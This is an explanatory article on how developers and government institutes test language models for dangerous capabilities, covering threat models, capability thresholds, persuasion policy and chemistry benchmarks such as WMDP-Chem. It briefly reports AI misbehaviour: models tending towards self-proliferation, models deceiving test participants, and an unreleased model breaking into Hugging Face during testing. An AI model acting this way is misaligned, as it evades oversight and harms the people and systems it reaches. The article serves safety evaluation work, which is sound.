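# Testing language models for risky abilities, from dangerous chemistry to convincing misinformation

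## What is being tested, and how did such testing begin?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would materially help cause serious harm. Companies that build language models run these tests, usually before releasing a new model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. The tests cover subjects including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, and the deception or manipulation of people. They differ by subject because the harm arises in different ways. In chemistry, the worry is that a person could do harm with what they learn from a model's answers. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims whatever the intent behind them, can do harm directly, but only if people believe it.

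### Models and benchmarks

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not, and they can train it to refuse certain requests. They then build the model into a product, which may include a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers. Developers do not write the model's abilities by hand at any of these stages, so they learn what a new model can do largely by trying it out.

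People usually test a language model with a benchmark, a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A mathematics benchmark, for example, gives the percentage of questions a system answers correctly. Developers want high scores and advertise them.

A dangerous-capability evaluation can look like an ordinary benchmark, with questions, answers and a score, but testers use the score differently. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, states that "an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability." It defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Testers therefore have to start from a threat model, a stated account of who might do what harm and where a model could help, and ask what that person could already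 do without the model. Much of the knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A pharmacist and a poisoner can ask the same question about a dose, and a benchmark of medical knowledge would score only whether the answer was correct.

### Can it, does it tend to, and do the protections hold?

Suppose a theatre for stage magic puts a chatbot in its foyer. The model behind the chatbot can explain how every trick on the programme works. To keep the tricks secret, the theatre has trained the model to decline when visitors ask and added a filter that blocks explanations before they reach the screen.

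A test of this chatbot could measure its capability, meaning whether the model would explain the tricks correctly if nothing held it back. It could also measure the model's propensity, which is how often it reveals a secret in ordinary conversation, or the strength of the safeguards, which is how well the training and the filter withstand a visitor determined to get the secret out.

What a model can do may differ from what it tends to do. Suppose a tester asks a theatre's chatbot to explain twenty magic tricks and it refuses each time. The record would contain no correct explanations, but the chatbot might still be able to give one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws the same distinction between competence, having an ability, and performance, displaying it successfully. Another chatbot might readily discuss the tricks but get every one wrong. It would have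 a high propensity to explain them but no capability to do so correctly, so it would not reveal the theatre's secrets.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, distinguishes capability tests, which help identify a hazard, from propensity tests, which help assess how likely the hazard is to cause harm. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes the results of capability tests as upper bounds on risk, since a model cannot do damage with an ability it lacks. But the bound is only as reliable as the elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model's refusals alone do not set an upper bound, because it may still have the ability being tested.

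There is some evidence that capability and propensity vary separately. *PropensityBench* (2025) scored models on their tendency towards unsafe actions and found that these scores were largely unrelated to the models' ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, had a very high rating but a much lower propensity score than most of the models rated above it. Propensity also varied by subject, which a single safety score would hide. It was consistently higher in cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model spreading or sustaining copies of itself) than in other areas.

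Abilities and tendencies also require different mathematics. In a standard model of test results, the chance that a test taker with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. Tendencies are different because too much or too little caution can spoil a result. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply the rising curve by a falling one, so that success is most likely when a tendency lies within a certain range. In their example, a model that likes red has to pick the fuller of two pots of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Across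 six families of models, they predicted behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. They measured mild traits, such as colour preference and aversion to risk, so the result supports the method more than any particular claim about dangerous behaviour.

Safeguard strength is harder to keep apart from propensity, because one kind of safeguard is a tendency. The theatre chatbot's refusals are a propensity when a tester counts how often it refuses ordinary visitors, and a safeguard when the tester tries to wear them down. Other safeguards are outside the model, such as the filter, the staff who review conversations, and a rule that only members may use the machine. The model's tendencies don't show whether those will work. Doing what it is asked does not by itself make a model safe. CSIS's guide points out that a model can obediently help a malicious user,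 and so be dangerous without departing from what its developers or users intended.

### Four kinds of test

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says that safety testing has historically focused mainly on capability, and that practically all useful assessments, of capability or propensity, are behavioural. Testers study a model's outputs because researchers do not yet understand its internal workings well enough to judge its safety from those. There are four main ways to do this. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the first three, and is an early statement of method from AISI, the British government's testing body (now the AI Security Institute).

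**Question sets** are the tests most like ordinary benchmarks: a model answers questions about a risky subject, and testers mark the answers. AISI calls these sets "broad but shallow". They are easy to repeat on every new model, so testers can use them to track trends and find areas to examine more closely. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, AISI found that the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. These results don't show whether anyone could put the models' knowledge to use.

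In **expert probing**, usually called red-teaming, specialists test a model for hours or days. They can follow up a promising answer and spot a plausible wrong one. Bengio and colleagues note that experts can adapt to the system they are testing, but that results vary with the make-up of the team, the instructions it receives and the tools the model can use. AISI describes these experts as both testing what the model can do and trying to break its safeguards, so readers of any red-teaming result have to check which of the two it reports.

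**Human uplift studies** measure how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already have, such as internet search. For example, one group of amateurs might attempt a task with a chatbot's help while another uses a search engine. The uplift would be the difference between the two groups' results.

**Experiments on belief** measure what people think after they have read a model's text or talked with it. Here the chatbot might argue for a false explanation of a trick. Researchers would then ask visitors how they thought the trick worked and compare their answers with those of visitors who had not had the conversation. The other three kinds of test can show that a model writes fluent falsehoods, but only this one measures efficacy, meaning how much an attempt to persuade people changes what they believe or do.

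### From a chemists' warning to safety frameworks

In 2022, drug-discovery chemists warned that AI programs that generate molecules for new medicines could be misused to design chemical weapons. Later that year, in August, OpenAI finished training the language model GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts to test it for risks. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare.

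OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) is an early example of testing that covers all three questions. It compares "GPT-4-early", which could follow instructions but had minimal protections, with "GPT-4-launch", which had the refusal training and other protections of the public release. OpenAI often used the early version to discuss the model's risks, since that version showed what GPT-4 could do with few protections. OpenAI did not use the raw model from pre-training because the experts had found it hard to use effectively. The company also built automatic tests of how likely a version was to produce forbidden kinds of content when a prompt invited it. These tests measured propensity and safeguards rather than knowledge. On most measures, the launch version behaved much more safely than the early one.

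The experts on unconventional weapons researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. With GPT-4 they finished sooner, in some cases by several hours, and were no less accurate. They also found many of its answers too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. This was a rough early version of an uplift study, because the experts did the research themselves, whereas, according to the report, the model would probably be most useful to people without formal scientific training. The team also did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for such a purpose. On disinformation (false claims that someone spreads in order to deceive), the red-teaming suggested that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. The red-teamers judged the model's output but did not measure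 its effect on what readers believed.

OpenAI disclosed that most of the experts had higher degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its choice of experts had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

Two months later, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave this sort of work a common vocabulary in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading developers. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of social and political order. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help obtain or build weapons and skill at shaping people's beliefs, "even towards untrue beliefs". As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating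 a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it misbehaved, regardless of how well it usually behaves. A developer who wanted to release such a model would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model would act as intended.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished dangerous capabilities from the propensity to apply them harmfully, and they counted a model's resistance to malicious users as part of propensity. AISI, which the British government launched at an international AI safety summit in November 2023, made safeguards a separate workstream. For its first technical results, in May 2024, AISI tested the chemical, biological, cyber and autonomous abilities of leading models and the effectiveness of their safeguards.

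Developers quickly adopted the term "dangerous capabilities". Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), has a section on them that cites Shevlane and colleagues, and it describes studies in which models tried to persuade or deceive human participants in one-to-one conversation. From 2023 several companies also began to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their most advanced models and respond to the results. According to Bengio and colleagues, 16 developers pledged to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 12 companies published or updated theirs in 2025. Most of these frameworks are built on a promise to apply stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance. These promises are mostly voluntary, and outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies keep them.

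The tests have to give warning early enough for safeguards to be ready. In a talk titled *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Google DeepMind's Mary Phuong said the company intends its evaluations to trigger some time before an ability becomes critical. According to a later Google report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's thresholds, but it was significantly better at assisting with cyberattacks than earlier Gemini models. Google responded by testing more often and working faster on safeguards in that area.

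## When does an ability become a concern?

A test can give early warning only if the developer has decided beforehand what to watch for. Most developers and government bodies decide this in much the same way as CSIS's guide, by asking whether an ability would remove a real obstacle on a believable path to serious harm, and for whom. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, breaks this idea into five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path from the ability to the harm, testers must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same people could not already cause it at the same scale and cost with older tools. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

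OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it meets all five conditions. Measurability differs from the other four because an ability can be harmful even if nobody can measure it. OpenAI therefore keeps a second list, called "research categories", for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the conditions.

### Actor, harm and obstacle

A threat model starts with a person or group, because how much an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows. OpenAI's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns novices, which it defines as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and its upper threshold mainly concerns experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. The stronger actor it describes is a team with millions of dollars and the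 support of recent PhDs from leading universities.

Testers' assumptions about who might misuse a model affect what they test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes Meta's tests of a programming model that anyone can download. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what someone could achieve by retraining the model. Meta says it intends to test this in future.

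Organisations also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic is concerned with events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) also covers harms that are already common, such as fake intimate images of real people. Two organisations can therefore disagree about whether to list an ability as a concern, even when they agree that a model has it.

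Whether an ability is a concern also depends on which obstacle it would remove. Anthropic's upper threshold is unusually explicit about this. It concerns models that could replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons of this kind. Without such a model, a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May 2026 so that it would "better track the threat model of concern". A model that supplies expertise improves the prospects of a team that lacks it, but may do very little for a team that lacks a laboratory.

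Nuclear weapons are an example of the second situation. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities to its research list. It pointed out that basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It added that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI still expects nuclear harms to be much more severe than radiological ones and still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about them.

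### The obstacles that remain

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same point about misuse in general in its voluntary draft guidance, NIST AI 800-1. NIST took public comments on the second version until March 2025. According to the institute, harming the public often requires someone to complete a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. The others may need physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or complicated work in the real world. Controls on dual-use materials may affect the real risk much more than a model's output does.

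An example with invented numbers shows why the rest of the chain matters. Suppose a plan has four steps, and a novice has a 1 in 10 chance of completing the first and a 1 in 2 chance of completing each of the others. If the chances are independent, the plan's chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%. A model that raised the first chance to 9 in 10 would raise the total to 11.25%, nine times as much. But if the last step required something the novice couldn't get, the total would be zero with or without the model.

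Risk also depends on how many people try. If N people each succeed with probability p, the expected number of successes is N × p, so a model can add risk by drawing in more people even if it barely improves anyone's chances. The institute lists this among the ways a model can contribute to harm, along with providing new methods and making existing actors more effective.

The remaining obstacles do not guarantee safety. In describing its preparations for more capable models in biology, OpenAI called physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, but not an absolute one. Testers also find it hard to check how effective the barriers are. They may be unable to match the time, money and expertise that a malicious group would have, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a realistic rehearsal could itself be dangerous or unethical.

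### Marginal risk

The institute limits its guidance to marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. Without such a limit, a public library would count as dangerous. Malicious people may also have better tools than a language model. The AI Alliance, an industry group, urged NIST to align its guidelines with the marginal-risk standard in an earlier US government report on models that anyone can download.

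What counts as "additional" depends on the baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Meta used a much more recent baseline for its Code World Model, comparing it with three capable models that people could already download, including Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model performed at or below their level on tests of chemistry and biology, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe.

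A baseline like Meta's is open to the objection that it shifts as new models are released. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed 12 companies' frameworks and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken collectively over time. Suppose a rule lets each new release increase the existing risk by up to 5%. After twenty releases that each add the full 5%, the risk would be about 2.65 times (1.05²⁰) its starting level, even though every developer had followed the rule. The danger is greatest with downloadable models, because a company cannot recall copies that other people have made, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

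A moving baseline is reasonable for judging a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can already download another that gives the same help. But it leaves no one responsible for the total risk added by successive releases. A fixed baseline accounts for that total, but every year it becomes harder to find out what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021, partly because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results.

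OpenAI uses both kinds. Its threshold for novices has a fixed baseline, but a separate clause allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition offers limited protection because it ties OpenAI's minimum to the safeguards of a less careful company. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

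Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its policy in 2026, saying that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry recommendations on its own.

### Four abilities

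Top marks in a chemistry exam do not meet the test, because an exam involves no malicious actor and no path to harm, and its subject matter is mostly in textbooks. Exam results can still be useful to testers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new AI laws, notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of ability but cannot establish that a model has reached it. A model that failed undergraduate chemistry even when testers had got its best performance would probably be a poor guide to anything harder. Testers would need to look more closely at a model that came top to find out whether it was a good guide.

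Suppose a model explains why a laboratory has to store two classes of chemical in separate cabinets. The people who published the rule want others to understand it, and anyone can look up the explanation. It therefore belongs in the lowest of OpenAI's three CBRN tiers, which covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". A crude filter might still block the answer because it mentions a danger, but refusing to give it would not hinder a malicious person and could make laboratories less safe.

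Helping a novice fix a failing laboratory step is a harder case. Written instructions seldom cover everything that can go wrong, and a beginner who gets stuck would normally need an experienced colleague. A model that can identify the cause from a description of the failure may therefore remove a real obstacle. Helping a student with a failed class experiment is no reason for concern, but the same skill might carry over to dangerous work. OpenAI's tiers distinguish between closely related kinds of help. Troubleshooting common failures is an example of the lowest tier, while the middle tier describes accurate help, similar to talking with a specialist, that a non-specialist would struggle to find elsewhere. Testers therefore have to ask how good the help is, for whom, and on what kind of task.

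The fourth person wants to spread propaganda. A model can quickly write a lot of it, but the main obstacle is that the person has no readers, no reputation and no way to distribute the text. A thousand articles that nobody reads do no more harm than one. The answer changes for someone who already has a large following or a network of accounts, because that person may well be short of material. It also changes if the model itself talks to the public, since a popular chatbot already has an audience.

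### How developers word their thresholds

In their frameworks, companies use threat models to set capability thresholds. The table compares the wording on chemical weapons in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Anthropic's July 2026 policy, and Meta's framework as *Code World Model Preparedness Report* summarises it.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
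| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "create known biological or chemical threats" | "tools available in 2021" |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert; or nobody, if the model works alone with tools and equipment | The expert could "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; the model alone could complete the production of a biological threat | No baseline stated |
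| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "create/obtain and deploy" weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No baseline stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "a well-resourced team" | Develop and deploy new weapons without recruiting a world-leading specialist | "the best AI models as of 2023" |
| Meta, CB1 | "low and moderate skill actors" | Gain access to "medium-impact biological and chemical weapons" | Downloadable models, in the 2026 assessment |
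| Meta, CB2 | "high-skill actors" | Gain access to "high-impact biological weapons" | Downloadable models, in the 2026 assessment |

All three companies set a lower threshold, at which more people could make weapons that already exist or do moderate harm, and an upper threshold, at which capable people could do something worse. OpenAI's lower threshold covers only creating a weapon, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. OpenAI requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Anthropic requires that the model "significantly help", but neither company defines these terms with a number.

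Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it could help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Amazon's February 2025 framework sets the threshold at expert-level, interactive instruction that provides more help than public research and tools, and would enable a non-specialist to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Amazon's threshold is harder to reach, because a model could make an attempt more likely to succeed without making success reliable.

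Chemistry also gets less attention than the headings imply. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. Meta's tests also concentrate on biological agents, and its upper outcome does not mention chemical weapons. A company can therefore report that a model is below its "chemical and biological" threshold based mainly on questions about biology.

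Critics find the wording too loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, because the frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores reflect what the frameworks promised in 2025, and companies may do more in practice.

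No test score corresponds directly to such wording, so the companies have to use judgement. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance, which suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, and then weighs them with other evidence. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks through a web browser, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system had reached that threshold. This is cautious, but it means that "High" can refer either to a demonstrated ability or to one that the company could not rule out.

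The wording may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during testing, and another model, Astra, had come close to, or perhaps reached, the Critical threshold for hacking. In September OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing definition of Critical.

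### Should developers track persuasion?

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, had thresholds for persuasion as well as for weapons, hacking and autonomy. The revision of 15 April 2025 removed the persuasion thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In the framework, OpenAI says that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It adds that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. Fortune reported that OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor for violations.

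OpenAI did not say which of its five conditions persuasion fails to meet, but the reasons are easy to infer. Propaganda tends to work gradually and on many people at once. Its effects are hard to separate from those of everything else people read and hear, and others have time to answer it. It would seldom cause thousands of deaths that anyone could trace to a model, and much of the damage can be corrected.

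Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal and quoted the old framework's top threshold for persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. The objection has force, because such an ability would undermine every safeguard that depends on a person's judgement, and it is hard to see why that would not be severe. Perhaps no model will ever have it, but OpenAI's other Critical thresholds also described abilities that none of its models had at the time, because they were written to plan ahead. Parts of the old category remain on the research list, which includes "successful social engineering attacks" (tricking people into giving access or information) under long-range autonomy, and deception under the undermining of safeguards.

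In September 2025, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the abilities for which its framework sets thresholds. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This is narrower than persuasion in general, since manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Requiring severe harm also addresses part of OpenAI's argument, because a model that only wrote good campaign leaflets would not reach the threshold.

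The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the Code, covers the same four. Harmful manipulation thus returned to OpenAI's published risks in May 2026, a year after the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document has a lower bar for harm and includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

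OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks and has written tiers of ability for each, but for manipulation it has no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release is often a better response to influence operations than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, because the same paragraph could come from a campaign volunteer or from someone running hundreds of false accounts, and only the pattern of use would tell them apart.

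Monitoring can detect misuse only after it starts, and only if the company can see what users are doing. The company cannot see this when people run a downloaded model themselves. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how much the model can change people's beliefs before anyone notices. A developer that does not test for this before release will have little idea how much that is.

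## What do tests of chemistry knowledge measure?

Chemistry knowledge is easier to test than persuasion before a model is released, because experts can agree in advance on the answer to a chemistry question. But nobody should publish the questions most directly relevant to weapons, and outsiders cannot check or repeat a test they cannot see. Test designers therefore usually use proxy questions, which are close enough to hazardous knowledge to indicate whether a model has it, but safe to ask and publish.

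### How experts build a question set

The best-known public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The chemistry part, WMDP-Chem, has 408 questions with four options each. Most earlier tests were private and covered only a few scenarios, so outside researchers could not use them to study ways of reducing the risk.

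To design WMDP, Li and colleagues began with threat models. For chemistry, they divided an attacker's work into stages, from obtaining materials to using the weapon. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face during these stages. Li and colleagues also sorted the knowledge into three levels of hazard. They wanted models to keep the lowest level, which is ordinary science, and they left the highest level out of the test because it would directly help someone build a weapon. WMDP's questions come from the middle level, which consists of precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Chemistry questions on a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, so the writers looked for ones near the boundary.

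Suppose the ghost in the magic theatre's best trick is a reflection in a hidden sheet of glass. A tester who did not want to print the secret could ask the theatre's chatbot why a window looks like a mirror at night. If the chatbot cannot answer, it probably cannot explain the ghost, but even if it can, it may not know how the trick works, because it would also have to connect the fact about windows with what happens on the stage.

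At least two experts from different organisations checked each WMDP question for quality. The team immediately removed any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts judged the sensitivity of every question in those subjects. With advice from outside lawyers, the team then checked the questions against US export controls, which restrict the release of some technical information.

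Because of these removals, a model could have hazardous knowledge that WMDP does not test. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help a malicious user. They do not conclude that a model with a high score could help one, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

The argument about low scores works only if the proxies are good. Li and colleagues have some evidence that they are from experiments on "unlearning", which means removing knowledge from a model after training. Their method cut one model's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by only one point. They also report that models with lower WMDP scores were less capable of malicious use. However, the method also removed some introductory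 virology, so it did not cleanly separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary knowledge of related topics.

These experiments covered only biology and hacking. Li and colleagues left out chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefits of unlearning it would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. There is therefore less evidence that WMDP-Chem is a good proxy than for the other two parts.

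### Guessing and sampling error

A model that guesses at random will get about a quarter of the answers right on a four-option test. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score is a = k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to k = (a − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 70% therefore corresponds to answering 0.45/0.75, or 60%, of the questions without guessing. This correction is rough because it assumes that every guess is a random pick from all four options. A model that can rule out two of them will do better than chance.

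The 408 questions are also only a sample of those that experts could have written. For a score of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/408), or about 2.27 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.4 points either way. Correcting for guessing lowers the score to 60% and widens the margin to about 5.9 points. The margin accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for faults in the test, such as poor proxies or questions that were in the model's training data.

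### WMDP-Chem in a recent model report

Developers still use WMDP-Chem. In November 2026 Reflection AI included it in the safety tests for Beam, a language model that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's score as 62.4%, which the company describes as "limited" capability. The other downloadable models in the report scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. GLM-5.3 scored highest, followed by GLM-5.2 with 77.5% and Kimi K3 with 77%.

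After correction for guessing, Beam's score is about 50% and GLM-5.3's is about 71%, a gap much too large to be due to luck. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 differ by only about three questions, which means very little. Reflection gives no score for human chemists on the same questions, so "limited" can only mean limited compared with other models.

Reflection's method of scoring also affects the result. The testing software counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D a model rated most probable as its answer. A model cannot refuse under this method, so the score reflects what it knows, unaffected by any tendency to decline. But many recent models do better when they can first work through a problem in writing, which this method does not allow. In its biology tests, by contrast, Reflection set each model to its highest level of reasoning and allowed it tens of thousands of words of output. Beam might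 therefore know, or be able to work out, considerably more chemistry than its score of 62.4% suggests.

Reflection notes that WMDP-Chem does not measure whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation or could apply its knowledge to a task with many steps. A higher score is therefore not enough to show that a model could help with chemical weapons in practice. The score also does not measure the strength of a model's safeguards.

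Reflection's overall conclusion is that Beam's chemical knowledge is comparable to that of other downloadable models and "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". The WMDP-Chem scores support the comparison but cannot support the second claim, because the test's designers removed the most sensitive questions, and without those no score can show where a model's knowledge stops. Reflection also relied on an outside assessment and on the practical barriers to misuse, but WMDP-Chem is the only test whose results appear in the report's section on chemical weapons. The section on biological weapons has results from eight tests, including a small trial with human participants.

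### Tests of ordinary chemistry

Other chemistry tests are not based on a threat model. Academic chemists created ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions on subjects such as organic and analytical chemistry, to find out how good language models were at chemistry. In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, the leader of the research group recalls that its members collected and reviewed questions daily, but did not know whether 20%, 50% or 80% would be an impressive score. To find out, they asked colleagues to take the test. The questions stored molecules as strings of text, which most chemists do not read easily, so the group first had to build a website that drew the structures.

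The leading models outscored the human participants on large parts of the test, and many did better than the PhD students who took it. According to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, models beat chemists in every topic area but could not reliably apply chemical reasoning or judge how well they had done. The group's leader suggested that if models excel at the exams chemists give students, chemists should reconsider what those exams test.

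*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities of large language models*, the paper that introduced ChemBench, mentions the worry that language models could help someone design chemical weapons. But a high score on ChemBench mainly indicates that a model would be useful to a chemist. Like an undergraduate exam, the test could help rule out danger if a model scored very low, but a high score cannot establish that the model is dangerous.

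TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous abilities in AI, nevertheless uses ChemBench as its indicator for chemical weapons. TakeOverBench's *Chemical weapons development* explains that WMDP's chemistry questions show "signs of saturation", meaning that they no longer separate the best models well. Switching to ChemBench deals with that problem, but what it tests is less closely related to weapons. The indicator can also go out of date. The site gave the top score as 66%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and noted that there had been no update for 13 months.

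### The British government's private test

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a Chemistry QA set of more than 280 questions on designing experiments, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general chemistry. The questions are open-ended, so a model has to produce an answer instead of recognising one, and blind guessing scores very few points. AISI keeps the questions private, which makes them less likely to have appeared in models' training data.

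To set an expert baseline, AISI gave the questions to people with relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience. They averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% on a similar biology set. AISI's example of equivalent experience is four or more years in biosecurity policy, and someone with that background may find laboratory questions harder than a practising chemist would.

In biology, models scored about 40% below the expert baseline in 2022, passed it at the beginning of 2024 and were up to 60% above it in 2025. Progress in chemistry is less clear. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* claims in a heading that models far surpass PhD-level expertise in both subjects, but the text beneath it makes that claim only for biology and describes chemistry as "fast catching up".

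The difference between the subjects may come partly from their baselines. In biology, a score 60% above the baseline of 38% is about 61%. In chemistry, the same score would be only 27% above the experts' 48%. Models could therefore do equally well on both sets and still appear to have a much larger lead in biology.

These results cover models released up to October 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and newer ones would probably score higher.

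### DualChem

On 28 October 2026 the data company Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. It is the first test from a research agreement between Scale and the former U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, and its specialists advised on the test's scope and question categories.

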